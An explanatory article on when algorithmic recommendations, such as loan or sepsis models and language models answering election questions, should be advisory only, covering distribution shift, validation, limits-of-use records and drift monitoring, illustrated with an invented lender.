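# Human oversight of algorithmic recommendations when conditions change: when automated advice should be advisory only

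## How a recommendation differs from a decision, and how data change

Algorithmic recommendation means using a statistical model to suggest what an organisation should do in a particular case, such as whether to lend to an applicant, test a patient or release a defendant on bail. The model finds patterns in past cases with known outcomes and applies them to new ones. Human oversight means that people decide how much weight to give the model's output, monitor whether it still performs well, and judge cases themselves when it does not. Changed conditions make oversight hard, because organisations trust a model that did well in tests on past data, and a pandemic, a new law or a different set of customers can make those tests a poor guide to its current performance.

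An invented lender will serve for worked numbers. It receives 1,000 small-business loan applications a month, and its model recommends approving or refusing each one. In normal conditions the model errs on 8% of them, or 80 a month: it recommends a loan to a firm that will default, or refusal of a firm that would have repaid. (A real lender never learns how the firms it refused would have done. For an invented one we can simply stipulate it.)

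### Levels of authority

The same model can be given very different amounts of authority. Researchers have graded such differences since Sheridan and Verplank created a ten-level scale of automation for undersea teleoperation, as *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) recounts. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of AI systems that keep computer services running, ranks a system's authority by the strongest action it takes without a new human decision. By this measure, a sophisticated diagnostic system that only recommends has less authority than a crude one that can carry out a single pre-approved repair.

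Applied to the invented lender, the test gives five levels.

| Level | What the model's output does | If no officer acts |
|---|---|---|
| Automated decision | Takes effect without a person judging the case | The model's answer stands |
| Reversible default | Takes effect unless a person steps in | The model's answer stands |
| Advisory only | Reaches the officer as one input, with no effect of its own | The application waits |
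| Shadow running | Goes into a log for later scoring, unseen and unused | The application waits |
| Suspension | Stays hidden from the officers who decide | The application waits |

Suspension and shadow running overlap. A lender that suspends its model may switch it off or keep it in shadow running, which costs little and leaves a record of how the model would have performed.

The most important boundary is between the second row, reversible default, and the third, advisory only. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026), a paper on AI in critical infrastructure, makes the same distinction between supervisory override and arrangements that make human approval part of the decision itself. If a loan officer is ill or overworked, loans still go through under a reversible default unless the officer objects, whereas under advisory only the applications wait in a queue until the officer reviews them.

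Real lenders move between these levels. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) follows a small-business lender in Zhejiang, China. Loan officers made its decisions from 2016 to 2020, and an AI system made all of them from 2021 to mid-2023. The company then brought officers back to decide each case using the system's recommendation and an online interview of about half an hour with the applicant. It did so partly because regulators had capped its interest rates at 24%, so the system could no longer offset high risk by charging higher rates. Competition was also pushing the company towards a broader range of clients, for whom the standard data were presumably less informative. On loans approved in 2024, the officers' terms earned more on average than the system's recommended terms would have, though the difference varied widely from loan to loan. The sample includes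 only approved loans, so it cannot show how many good firms the officers turned away.

### How an adviser comes to decide

A formally advisory system can still determine the outcome of most cases. In the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), technology executive Tony Bader describes how this usually happens. A credit officer signs the decision, but the system has already ranked the options, summarised the evidence and set one answer as the default. Bader's piece is opinion and includes no measurements, but economists have both modelled and measured the effect of a default.

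The model comes from McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. Put in lending terms, an officer chooses between a safe action (refuse) and a risky one (approve). Refusing a firm that would have repaid costs c₁, and lending to a firm that defaults costs c₂. An officer who cares only about these costs should lend whenever the probability of default is no higher than

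c₁ / (c₁ + c₂).

McLaughlin and Spiess then add a personal cost, Δ, which the officer bears only after lending against a recommendation to refuse and seeing the firm default. It may stand for an audit, a reprimand, or the sting of a loss measured against the recommended choice. When the recommendation is to refuse, the threshold drops to

c₁ / (c₁ + c₂ + Δ).

Suppose that at the invented lender c₁ is 1 and c₂ is 4, so the officer should lend at any risk up to 20%. If Δ is also 4, the threshold falls to about 11%. Suppose an officer has talked to the owner, has allowed for everything the recommendation reveals, and puts the risk at 15%. That officer should lend but will refuse, and the lender loses the benefit of information that the officer had and the model lacked.

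In the model, the larger the personal cost, the more often people follow the recommendation and the worse the organisation does. In some settings, giving any recommendation leads to worse decisions than giving none. If people interpret recommendations correctly, this cannot happen without the personal cost, because they can only gain from a recommendation. That relies on a strong assumption, that the designer and the officer both know how outcomes, the officer's information and the machine's information are related. After conditions change, neither of them knows this, so a recommendation could make decisions worse even without the personal cost.

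Evidence that recommendations influence decisions in this way comes from Kentucky's bail courts, which Albright (2025) studied in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*. Judges there could already see a risk prediction for each defendant when, in June 2011, a new policy added a recommendation not to require money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Lenient decisions in those cases rose by 50%, partly because the policy also required judges to consider the predictions, which a few had been ignoring. Albright estimated that judges had already been using the predictions in about 80% of cases, and so put the effect of the recommendation alone at 30–40% for marginal cases. The likely reason for this effect, according to Albright, is that when a recommended release goes wrong, part of the blame falls on whoever designed the recommendation.

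In 2017, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement changed its risk-assessment tool so that it never recommended release, though officers could still order it. In *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, Hausman (2025) found that releases fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%, and that supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who departed from the tool to release someone. The agency changed the tool's predictions at the same time, as Albright points out, so the fall cannot be attributed entirely to the change in recommendations.

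Paperwork can also discourage staff from rejecting a recommendation. Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* (2025) describes a Home Office tool that recommends immigration cases for enforcement. According to the complaint, caseworkers must justify rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one. In a document from the UK data protection regulator, the ICO, the Home Office maintains that the tool only recommends, that staff may accept or reject its recommendations, and that they have no targets for either. Both accounts can be true. A right to disagree is weaker when staff must explain each disagreement in writing, so an organisation that wants to know which of its systems are really advisory has to look at the burden that rejecting a recommendation places on staff.

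One remedy, proposed by McLaughlin and Spiess, is to withhold the recommendation where the algorithm is least certain. This gives up some information but lets people use their own information without distortion. Their later paper, *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (2024), treats "no recommendation" as a third output that forces the person to make an active decision. It also cites a review of 53 studies that compared people alone, algorithms alone and people with algorithmic help. The combination performed best in only 16 of them.

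### Accuracy belongs to a model and a population together

The invented lender's 8% reflects both its model and the firms that happened to apply. Similarly, *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* (Huang, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2022) lists patient demographics, disease prevalence, scanner type and hospital workflow among the factors that can alter a model's performance while the model stays the same.

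To say exactly what has changed, statisticians write x for what the model reads about a case (here turnover, trade, years in business, credit score) and y for the outcome (the firm repays or defaults). The joint distribution P(x, y) records how often each combination of the two turns up. It factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x) = P(y) P(x|y).

P(x) is the mix of applicants, and P(y|x) is the chance of default for an applicant with given inputs. P(y) is the overall default rate, and P(x|y) is the mix of inputs among defaulters or among good payers. A distribution shift is any difference between the joint distribution of the data used to test the model and that of the data it now receives. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) derives the three standard types of shift by holding one factor fixed and letting another change.

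In **covariate shift**, P(x) changes but P(y|x) does not. Suppose 80% of the invented lender's applicants are shops, on which the model errs 6% of the time, and 20% are restaurants, on which it errs 16% of the time. The overall error rate is 8%, as in the earlier example. A marketing campaign then brings in restaurants until they make up half of all applicants. If each group is otherwise unchanged, the overall error rate rises to 11%.

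In **label shift**, also called prior probability shift, P(y) changes but P(x|y) does not. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 applicants would default, and that the model wrongly approves 35% of these and wrongly refuses 5% of the 900 good payers. It makes 35 errors on the first group and 45 on the second, again 80 in total. Rival lenders then stop serving weak firms, which apply here instead, and the number of would-be defaulters per 1,000 applicants doubles to 200. Their applications look like those of earlier defaulters, so the model still wrongly approves 35% of them. It now makes 70 errors on this group and 40 on the 800 good payers, 110 in total. Of the firms the model approves, 8.4% would now default, up from 3.9%.

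In **concept shift**, P(y|x) changes while, in the pure case, P(x) stays the same. The same applicants submit the same papers and the model makes the same recommendations, but a rise in energy prices causes 30 approved firms to default that would previously have repaid. Errors rise from 80 to 110. *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025), a study of American car loans, describes a real case in which forbearance (permission to postpone debt payments) inflated credit scores during the COVID-19 pandemic, so that a given score belonged to a weaker borrower than before.

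All three shifts leave the invented lender with an error rate of 11%, so the lender can't tell from the rate alone which one has occurred. The remedies, however, differ. Under covariate shift, the relationship between inputs and outcomes in the old records still holds, but the mix of cases has changed. The standard correction, importance weighting, counts each old case in proportion to how common its type has become. Reweighting can't recover a relationship that has itself changed, as in concept shift. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls concept shift the hardest type for any model that learns from examples, because no model can be robust to arbitrary changes in that relationship.

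Real shifts are rarely of a single type. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes that covariate and label shift are popular assumptions partly because they are easy to compute with, and studies a type that combines them. In credit risk, *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) proposes diagnosing a scorecard's decline by elimination. The method first tests whether a changed mix of borrowers explains the decline, then tests for covariate shift, and attributes any remaining decline to the model itself, which is how concept shift would show up. That remainder also includes anything the earlier tests missed.

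The type of shift also depends on the model's inputs. Huang and colleagues observe that a model trained to predict COVID-19 deaths before vaccination would badly overestimate them afterwards. If vaccination status is not an input, the same chest image now corresponds to a lower risk of death, which is concept shift. If the model had used vaccination status and its training data had included vaccinated patients, much of the shift would have been a change in the mix of patients.

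### Regime change, and what resembles it

A regime change is a lasting change in the process that produces the data, such as a pandemic, a new law or a financial crisis, and it can cause all three types of statistical effect at once. Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz, in *Models behaving badly*, describe one in American online lending to small businesses. In March 2020, applications more than doubled at their peak, and applicants' credit quality improved. Loan offers then fell to less than a tenth of their peak, and many lenders stopped operating on the platform. Someone monitoring only applicants' credit quality would have seen the improvement and missed the fall in lending. The terms of the remaining offers barely reflected how exposed a firm was to the pandemic.

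Gradual drift is easier to handle than a regime change. If the invented lender's customers move from cash to card payments over several years, their turnover records become fuller, and regular retraining on recent cases can keep up. After a regime change, there are few recent cases to train on, and the many older ones describe a process that has ended.

A single unusual case is not a shift in the data. If one of 1,000 loan applications comes from a travelling circus, an officer should judge it without relying on the model, but it is no reason to change the model's authority over the other 999.

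A broken data feed can also change the data. If the firm that supplies company accounts starts sending turnover in thousands instead of units, every applicant's turnover appears to fall a thousandfold overnight. P(x) as the model receives it shifts more than in most recessions, though nothing has happened to the businesses. The lender needs to repair the feed. Retraining on the corrupted figures would build the fault into the next model.

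### People can get worse too

A shift in conditions can impair people as well as models. If the invented lender hands cases to its officers when its model's error rate rises from 8% to 11%, it is assuming that the officers are still as accurate as before, and they may not be.

The clearest evidence concerns changes in how often something occurs. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases together, half of which showed cancer. Experts missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in the ordinary, low-prevalence work. In an artificial baggage-screening task that *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites, cutting the share of bags with a target from 50%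 to 1% raised the miss rate four-fold. However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no such rise, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy. A reasonable guess from these results is that loan officers become more likely to miss bad risks after some calm years.

People may also rely on advice when they should not. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) reports an experiment by Chiang and Yin in which participants relied on a model more for cases unlike its training data, where it performed worse. This goes beyond automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output instead of looking for evidence oneself.

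In lending, the evidence is mixed. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2020) analysed 140,000 car-loan applications randomly assigned to human or machine underwriters. The machine's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower incidence of default, so people may do worse to begin with. Khoei compared similar borrowers on either side of credit-score cut-offs and found no significant difference between the two methods in stable times. After the pandemic began, defaults on automated loans rose relative to those that people had underwritten. Human underwriters had made smaller loans over shorter terms and discounted the inflated scores. This is the best evidence for returning cases to people, but it has limits. The cut-offs lay at fairly high credit scores, and both methods could have got worse even though people did relatively better. Lenders that used both methods also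 moved only a modest share of loans to people, partly because they had too few underwriters.

The invented lender also needs to know how often its officers are wrong on the same cases when they don't see the recommendation. Suppose their error rate was 10% before the shift, and the shift has raised the model's from 8% to 11%. If the officers' rate is still 10%, having them decide all 1,000 applications unaided prevents 10 errors a month, leaving aside which errors cost more. If the shift has raised their rate to 14%, the same change adds 30 errors a month.

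## Setting the limits of use before the system goes live

The hypothetical lender could compare its model with its officers only because it knew how often each had been wrong before conditions changed. An organisation has to collect those figures, and record the conditions under which it collected them, before anyone relies on the system. The recorded conditions are the system's limits of use, and a loan officer can use them to check whether this month's applications resemble the ones on which the model did well.

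### What to write down

Limits help only if staff can check a case against them. The invented lender defines its population as first-time applicants with 2 to 50 employees and at least two years of accounts, because "small businesses" would be too vague. This definition excludes a new café and an existing borrower who wants to refinance. The lender also states the period its data cover (2021 to 2024) and its sites, which for a lender are its application channels (its own website and two branches). If it starts taking applications from brokers, those fall outside the limits until someone has tested the model on them.

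For every input, the lender records who supplies it, in what unit, and what staff should do when it is missing. Missing inputs can rule out many cases. Epic Systems, an American supplier of hospital records software, offers a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour of care unless a blood count has come back. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) found that between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases at four US health systems arose in that first hour with no blood count. A hospital that wrote only "adult patients" in its limits would leave nurses waiting for alarms that the model could not reliably give in those cases.

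The record should include the policies in force, such as the pandemic forbearance in Khoei's car loans and the interest-rate cap in Zhejiang, because they shaped the outcomes the model learned from. It should also include the organisation's own rules. If the invented lender has always required a personal guarantee from the owner, its default rates reflect that requirement, and dropping it would take the model outside its limits.

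The list of assumptions is the hardest entry to write. Dozens are possible, so it is better to pick the few whose failure would make the test results worthless, and to word each so that evidence could show it to be false. The invented lender might write "a given credit score carries the same risk as it did in 2024", which would fail under concept shift, and "rival lenders still serve weak firms", whose failure caused the label shift described earlier. A real lender sees outcomes only for the loans it made, so it must also assume that its test results hold for the kinds of firm it used to refuse.

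### Testing on later periods and other sites

The usual way to test a model is to shuffle the past cases, train on most of them and test on the rest. In this random split, the test cases come from the same months and branches as the training cases and were decided under the same rules. The result therefore estimates the model's error on the old distribution P(x, y), but the organisation wants to know its error on next year's. A random split can also put the same person in both halves, which lets the model score well by recognising individuals. *TRIAGE*, a guide to evaluating diagnostic AI (Fazilati, Rajabi and colleagues, 2026), recommends keeping all of a patient's records on one side of the split and testing on later periods and at other institutions.

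Temporal validation, or testing a model on a later period than it was trained on, can be done by splitting existing data by date. For a model that predicts the success of fertility treatment, *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models* describes training on 6,166 treatment cycles from 2019 to 2022 and testing on 1,607 from January 2023 to June 2024. Suppose the hypothetical lender does the same. A random split of its records gives an error rate of 7%, while training on 2021 to 2023 and testing on 2024 gives 8%. The lender should record 8% as the error rate and treat the gap as a warning that the model loses accuracy with age.

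Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, measured this gap in intensive care at a Boston hospital. They sorted patients into four groups by year of admission, from 2008–2010 to 2017–2019. They trained neural networks on the earliest group, using what staff knew four hours after admission to predict death, a long stay, the need for mechanical ventilation, and sepsis. They then tested the networks on other patients from the same years and on patients from each later group. Sepsis prediction worsened most. The table gives their results for 100 patients, 11 of whom develop sepsis, when the alarm goes off at a predicted risk of 10%.

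| Years in training data | Years in test data | False alarms | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2010 | 2008–2010 | 25 | 4 |
| 2008–2010 | 2017–2019 | 32 | 5 |
| 2008–2016 | 2017–2019 | 29 | 3 |
| 2017–2019 | 2017–2019 | 23 | 4 |

The first row shows the performance doctors would have expected based on a random split. The second shows that the same model would have produced seven more false alarms and one more missed case per 100 patients nearly a decade later. Retraining on data up to 2016 removed three of the extra false alarms and reduced missed cases to below the first row's level. Guo and colleagues also tried several techniques designed to learn only patterns that stay stable over time, but none clearly beat ordinary retraining.

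This result is now old, and it comes from one hospital and a model that nobody updated. The records gave dates only in three-year bands, to protect patients' identities, so the decline may have been gradual or sudden. Still, predictions of death and ventilation changed much less than those of sepsis, so an organisation that uses one system for several tasks needs a temporal test for each.

A model's performance does not always decline over time. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested their own models for sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury at two German hospitals, using data from later years that included the start of the pandemic. They found no significant year-to-year change in their main measure, the AUROC. This is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient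 who develops the condition than to a random one who does not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

In the German study, calibration did shift for sepsis and delirium. A model is well calibrated if, among patients to whom it gives a 20% risk, about 20% develop the condition. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues detected no loss of clinical usefulness from the shift, but a shift may reduce usefulness elsewhere. *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients* reports a small test on 152 later patients in which the model still ranked them well, with an AUROC of 0.88, but overstated their risk on average. Overstated risk would be expensive for a lender. A model that reports double every firm's true risk still ranks the firms correctly, but a firm with a true risk of 12% shows 24%, and an officer who lends at any risk up to 20% will refuse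 it. A temporal test therefore has to check calibration as well as ranking wherever staff compare the score with a fixed threshold.

External validation, which means testing a model at sites that weren't involved in building it, often produces bigger surprises. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version of its sepsis model. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three outside studies and reported 0.65. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of individual results from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

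The second version of the sepsis model had a higher AUROC than the first at every site. Wong and colleagues followed it through 227,091 patient encounters between 2023 and 2025 and found AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92. But the score at which an alarm would catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. Each site therefore has to set its own threshold as part of the limits of use. All four health systems had also tuned the model on their own past patients before launch, so the study gives no evidence about how it performs without tuning.

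Wong and colleagues had to measure the model while staff were using it. Their definition of sepsis depends partly on doctors ordering cultures and antibiotics. Because an alarm can prompt those orders, the model may look more accurate than it is. Shadow running avoids this problem by hiding the alarms from staff, so they cannot affect what doctors do. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* places shadow running after tests on past data and before live use. The same paper recommends matching the amount of testing to how widely the organisation will use the model and how serious its errors would be, so a hospital that builds a model only for itself needs results from elsewhere less.

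### How much authority to start with

Good test results make a system eligible for use, but how much authority it should have on its first day depends mostly on the work it will be part of.

Errors differ in cost and in how easily someone can undo them. An error counts as reversible only if someone is likely to notice it. At the invented lender, lending to a firm that defaults costs four times as much as refusing a good one, and the lender can't call the money back. Automating refusals is less safe than it looks, even though a refused firm can appeal, because most refused firms go elsewhere and the lender never hears about its mistake.

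Some decisions must be made too quickly for advisory use. A bank that must block a suspicious card payment within a second can't ask a person first, so it must either let the system act or do without it. Few decisions are that urgent. A loan applicant can wait several days. In the study by Wong and colleagues, the median warning time before the onset of sepsis ranged from 1.9 to 10.3 hours across the four health systems, which is usually long enough for a doctor to examine the patient.

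Slow outcomes are a reason to give the algorithm less authority, because errors accumulate before anyone can count them. Suppose defaults take a year to appear and a shift in conditions raises the hypothetical lender's errors from 80 to 110 a month. By the time the lender has complete results for the first bad month, it has made about 360 extra errors. The same shift would do far less damage in a business that learns its outcomes within a day.

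Human review is most valuable when reviewers have information the model lacks. In Zhejiang, officers got this information from the interviews. An officer who sees only the form used as the model's input may still catch a typing error, but has little basis for overruling the model's estimate of the odds. Before paying for review, an organisation should ask its staff to name what they know about a case that isn't in the model's inputs.

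Finally, someone must be able to take over. The sum for the invented lender is short:

1,000 applications × 20 minutes = 20,000 minutes, or about 333 hours a month.

An officer who can give 120 hours a month to new applications can decide 360 of them without the model, so the lender needs three officers to decide every case unaided. Suppose officers take only eight minutes per case when they have a recommendation. The work then takes 133 hours a month, and a manager who wants to save money will employ two officers. If the model fails, those two can decide only 720 cases a month, and the other 280 join a queue that grows every month. A lender that staffs for eight-minute reviews therefore has too few officers to suspend its model without building up a backlog.

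Demand may also rise just as the model fails, as it did in American online small-business lending in March 2020. If applications doubled, the invented lender's officers would need 667 hours to handle them, the work of six people. A shortage of underwriters also held back the car lenders Khoei studied.

If there are too few officers to review every application promptly, the lender needs a rule for which ones they review first. They can start with the largest loans, since these can lose the most and the size of the request is on the form. Letting the model sort out the easy cases would mean relying on the system that staff have just stopped trusting. The lender can also stop taking new applications for a while. The review order and the pause are both much easier to agree on before launch than during a crisis.

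The invented lender's expensive errors are hard to reverse, its outcomes come late and its applicants can wait. These conditions favor making the model advisory only, provided the lender employs the third officer. The model should first run in shadow for three months, which is too short to reveal defaults but long enough to expose broken data feeds and show how often the model and the officers disagree. The lender can consider giving the model more authority in stages once loan outcomes are available.

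### Language models as advisers

An organisation that uses a general-purpose language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, usually doesn't know what data the model learned from. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) points out that developers' choices about training are opaque to the people who rely on the answers. Without that information, nobody outside the developer can tell whether a case resembles the training data. The model's knowledge also goes out of date, and the provider can replace the version at any time. The organisation can instead list the tasks it has tested and treat everything else as outside the limits.

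American voting rules illustrate this because they differ between states, change often and have official answers. In June 2026, de la Fuente and colleagues put ordinary voters' questions to six models, all with web search switched on. They chose ten states partly because the rules there had recently changed. In English, 12% of the answers were outdated or wrong. For the 2026 elections, Arizona gave voters five calendar days after Election Day to fix a mismatched signature on a postal ballot, but even with web search, five of the six models gave the older limit of five business days.

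How staff ask a question also affects the answer. Utah asks postal voters for four identification digits but will still count a ballot without them if the signature matches. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. Only 4 of 36 answers to broader questions about postal voting did, though the rule was relevant there too. A test of direct questions can therefore overstate how well a model will handle the same facts within a larger task.

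*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports on another test, which the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned on seven AI products. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example by causing them to miss a deadline. About a third of Claude's answers were outdated or inaccurate, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

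A model can also behave differently depending on the interface. In the June test, de la Fuente and colleagues used developer interfaces for five of their six models. These may lack safeguards in the companies' consumer products, so voters might have seen different answers. An organisation should test a language model with the same interface, settings and instructions that its staff will use.

States United's *AI and Elections* (2026), a study by an American nonprofit, reports a much better result. It found factual errors in 6.9% of Google AI's answers and 8.2% of ChatGPT's in autumn 2025, and none from either in early 2026. States United limits the finding of no errors to the questions, three states and weeks it tested. ChatGPT's error rate of one in ten the following October does not prove that it got worse, since the questions were different. A language model's error rate describes a particular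 set of questions at a particular time, but a buyer who sees only the zero could easily mistake it for a general property of the product.

During the States United study, around 2 February 2026, Google AI began answering many election questions with only a list of links instead of a written summary. The summaries had mentioned the state's official election website 55.6% of the time, but the lists never did. The summaries came back on some later days. An organisation that had approved the product in January would have been using a quite different product under the same name in February.

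Suppose the invented lender's officers want a language model to answer questions about lending rules. The compliance team writes 200 questions with known answers, many about rules that changed in the past year and some buried in longer requests. Even if the model gets all 200 right, its true error rate on such questions could be as high as about 1.5%, because the upper 95% limit after n independent trials with no errors is roughly 3/n. The limits of use then specify the version, the interface, the date of the test and the one approved task. That task does not include advising on whether to approve a loan, however sensible the model's opinion may sound. A new version goes back to shadow running until it passes the test again. Because the provider may not announce every change, someone also asks the model 20 of the questions each week.

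### A one-page record

Bank supervisors expect fuller documentation than the page below, but staff under pressure need something they can read in a minute. The page is the hypothetical lender's record for its loan model. The language model would have a separate page.

The owner must review the model's authority whenever a trigger is reached, so the lender has to set each trigger early enough to leave time for the review. The model errs on 6% of shops and 16% of restaurants, so its overall error rate would reach the officers' 10% if restaurants made up 40% of applicants. The lender therefore sets the trigger for the restaurants' share at 30%, where the expected error rate is 9%. The owner must be a named person who can suspend the model without anyone else's approval, preferably someone whose pay does not depend on the number of loans.

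| Entry | The invented lender's record |
|---|---|
| System and authority | Loan model, version 3. Advisory only, after three months of shadow running |
| Population | First-time applicants with 2 to 50 employees and at least two years of accounts |
| Period | Training data from 2021 to 2023, test data from 2024 |
| Sites | Own website and two branches. No brokers |
| Input sources | Supplier, unit and maximum age of each input. No recommendation if turnover is missing |
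| Policies in force | Current interest-rate rules, no forbearance scheme, personal guarantee from the owner |
| Assumptions | Credit scores carry the same risk as in 2024. Rival lenders still serve weak firms |
| Test results | Model wrong on 8% of cases, officers without it on 10% |
| Triggers | Restaurants above 30% of a month's applicants; model errors above 10%; a new lending or insolvency law; a supplier changing its data format; any assumption failing |
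| Owner | Head of credit risk, with a named deputy. Either can suspend the model the same day |
| Fallback | Three named officers decide up to 1,080 cases a month without the model, largest loans first. Above that, the lender stops taking new applications |
| Expiry | Twelve months after launch, unless the lender has repeated the tests |

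## Detecting a change in the inputs before outcomes are known

The trigger for model errors is the slowest on the invented lender's page, because a bad loan can take a year to default. But applications arrive every day, and the lender can compare them with the ones in its test data without waiting for outcomes. This comparison gives early warning of trouble, but it does not measure the model's accuracy.

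### Range and missing-data checks

The simplest checks apply a fixed rule to each value as it arrives. For example, turnover can't be negative, and a firm's opening date can't be in the future. The lender also counts missing values. If 2% of applications normally lack a credit score and this week 15% do, something has probably broken. A sensible minimum for turnover would catch the accounts supplier's switch to reporting in thousands.

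They miss wrong values that look plausible. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music streaming service that matches each subscriber to a listening log. When the match fails, the system fills in the missing value with a zero, which is a valid amount of listening. The lender therefore has to count missing values before its software fills them in.

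### Comparing one variable at a time

The next step is to compare a variable's whole distribution with its distribution in the test data. Banks often use the population stability index (PSI) for this. The lender divides the variable into bands, writes e for the share of cases it expects in a band and a for the actual share, and adds up over the bands:

PSI = Σ (a − e) ln(a / e).

Each term is zero when the two shares match and positive when they differ. Suppose the lender drew four revenue bands so that each held 25% of the firms in its test data, and this month's applicants are larger firms.

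| Revenue band | Expected share | Observed share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 25% | 10% | 0.137 |
| Second | 25% | 20% | 0.011 |
| Third | 25% | 30% | 0.009 |
| Highest | 25% | 40% | 0.070 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | about 0.23 |

By custom, a PSI below 0.1 counts as stable, one between 0.1 and 0.25 as a moderate change, and anything higher as a large one. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, gives 0.2 as another common cut-off. This month's PSI exceeds it. Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) point out in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* that such rules of thumb are hard to justify statistically.

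The PSI is harder to interpret in small samples because it varies more by chance. If nothing has changed, the PSI multiplied by the number of cases roughly follows a chi-squared distribution. With four bands and 1,000 applicants, the PSI exceeds 0.008 by chance about one month in twenty. At a small branch with 30 applicants, it exceeds 0.25 about as often.

More seriously, the PSI measures only movement between bands. Suppose each band keeps its 25% share, but the default rate doubles inside every band, from 16%, 12%, 8% and 4% to 32%, 24%, 16% and 8%. The PSI for revenue is zero, yet 200 of the 1,000 applicants would now default instead of 100. If the other inputs haven't changed either, the model still refuses the same 110 firms (65 defaulters and 45 good payers at the old rates). It therefore approves at least 90 firms that will default, up from 35. Because a bad loan costs four times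 as much as a wrong refusal, the monthly cost of errors rises from 185 to at least 360.

The lender should also track the model's recommendations, since these combine the inputs in the way that matters for the decision. Under label shift, they even allow an estimate of the new default rate. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) suggests a method of this kind, black box shift estimation, for medical AI. The lender's model refuses 65% of would-be defaulters and 5% of good payers. If a share π of applicants would default, the model refuses

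0.65π + 0.05(1 − π)

of them. That comes to 11% when π is 10%. When rival lenders stopped serving weak firms, refusals rose to 17%, and solving for π gives 20%, a year before the defaults themselves. The estimate is only good if the new defaulters' applications look like the old ones'.

### Many variables, many false alarms

A lender that tests 20 independent variables a month, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm in a month when nothing has changed (1 − 0.95²⁰). The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. This keeps the monthly chance of any false alarm below 5% but makes real changes harder to detect.

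With large samples, statistical tests also detect differences too small to matter. Solozobov cites a study of working supply-chain models in which every Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard comparison of two distributions, found a highly significant difference, but none of the differences was meaningful in practice.

Some variables change by design. Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, planted changes in 137.5 million rows of data from the online retailer Trendyol. Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on each variable, even with the Bonferroni correction, raised an alarm every time, whether or not there was a planted change, because some columns behaved like identification numbers. Application numbers would trigger the same false alarms for the invented lender, because this month's are all higher than last year's.

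Testing each variable separately also misses changes in how the variables relate to each other. Suppose the lender's youngest firms used to have the lowest turnover and now have the highest. The distributions of age and turnover can each stay the same, but a test on whole rows of data can detect the change. The best such test that Pullu and colleagues tried detected 80.4% of the stronger planted changes, with a false-alarm rate of 3.2%, but was unreliable on the weaker ones. The rows included an artificial outcome column, so these figures do not show how the test would perform on inputs alone.

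### A classifier that tells old cases from new

The lender can also compare whole rows by training a classifier to tell old cases from new. It takes 1,000 applications from its test data and 1,000 from this month, and labels them "old" and "new". It trains the classifier on half of each group and checks how many of the other 1,000 it labels correctly. If nothing has changed, the classifier should get about half of them right, and will exceed 52.6% only about one time in twenty. A score of 60% would mean that the applications have changed, and the lender can start looking for the change in the inputs that helped the classifier most.

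This replaces 20 tests with one and covers combinations of variables. The lender has to leave out application numbers and dates because they would let the classifier score 100% every month. The method needs a fair number of cases, and it detects harmless changes as readily as harmful ones.

### Disagreement between models that fit the old data

Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M) checks for changes more closely tied to accuracy. Many different models can fit the same old data about equally well, and their answers diverge mainly on kinds of cases that are scarce in that data. Unusual disagreement over this month's applications suggests that many of them resemble few of the cases the model learned from.

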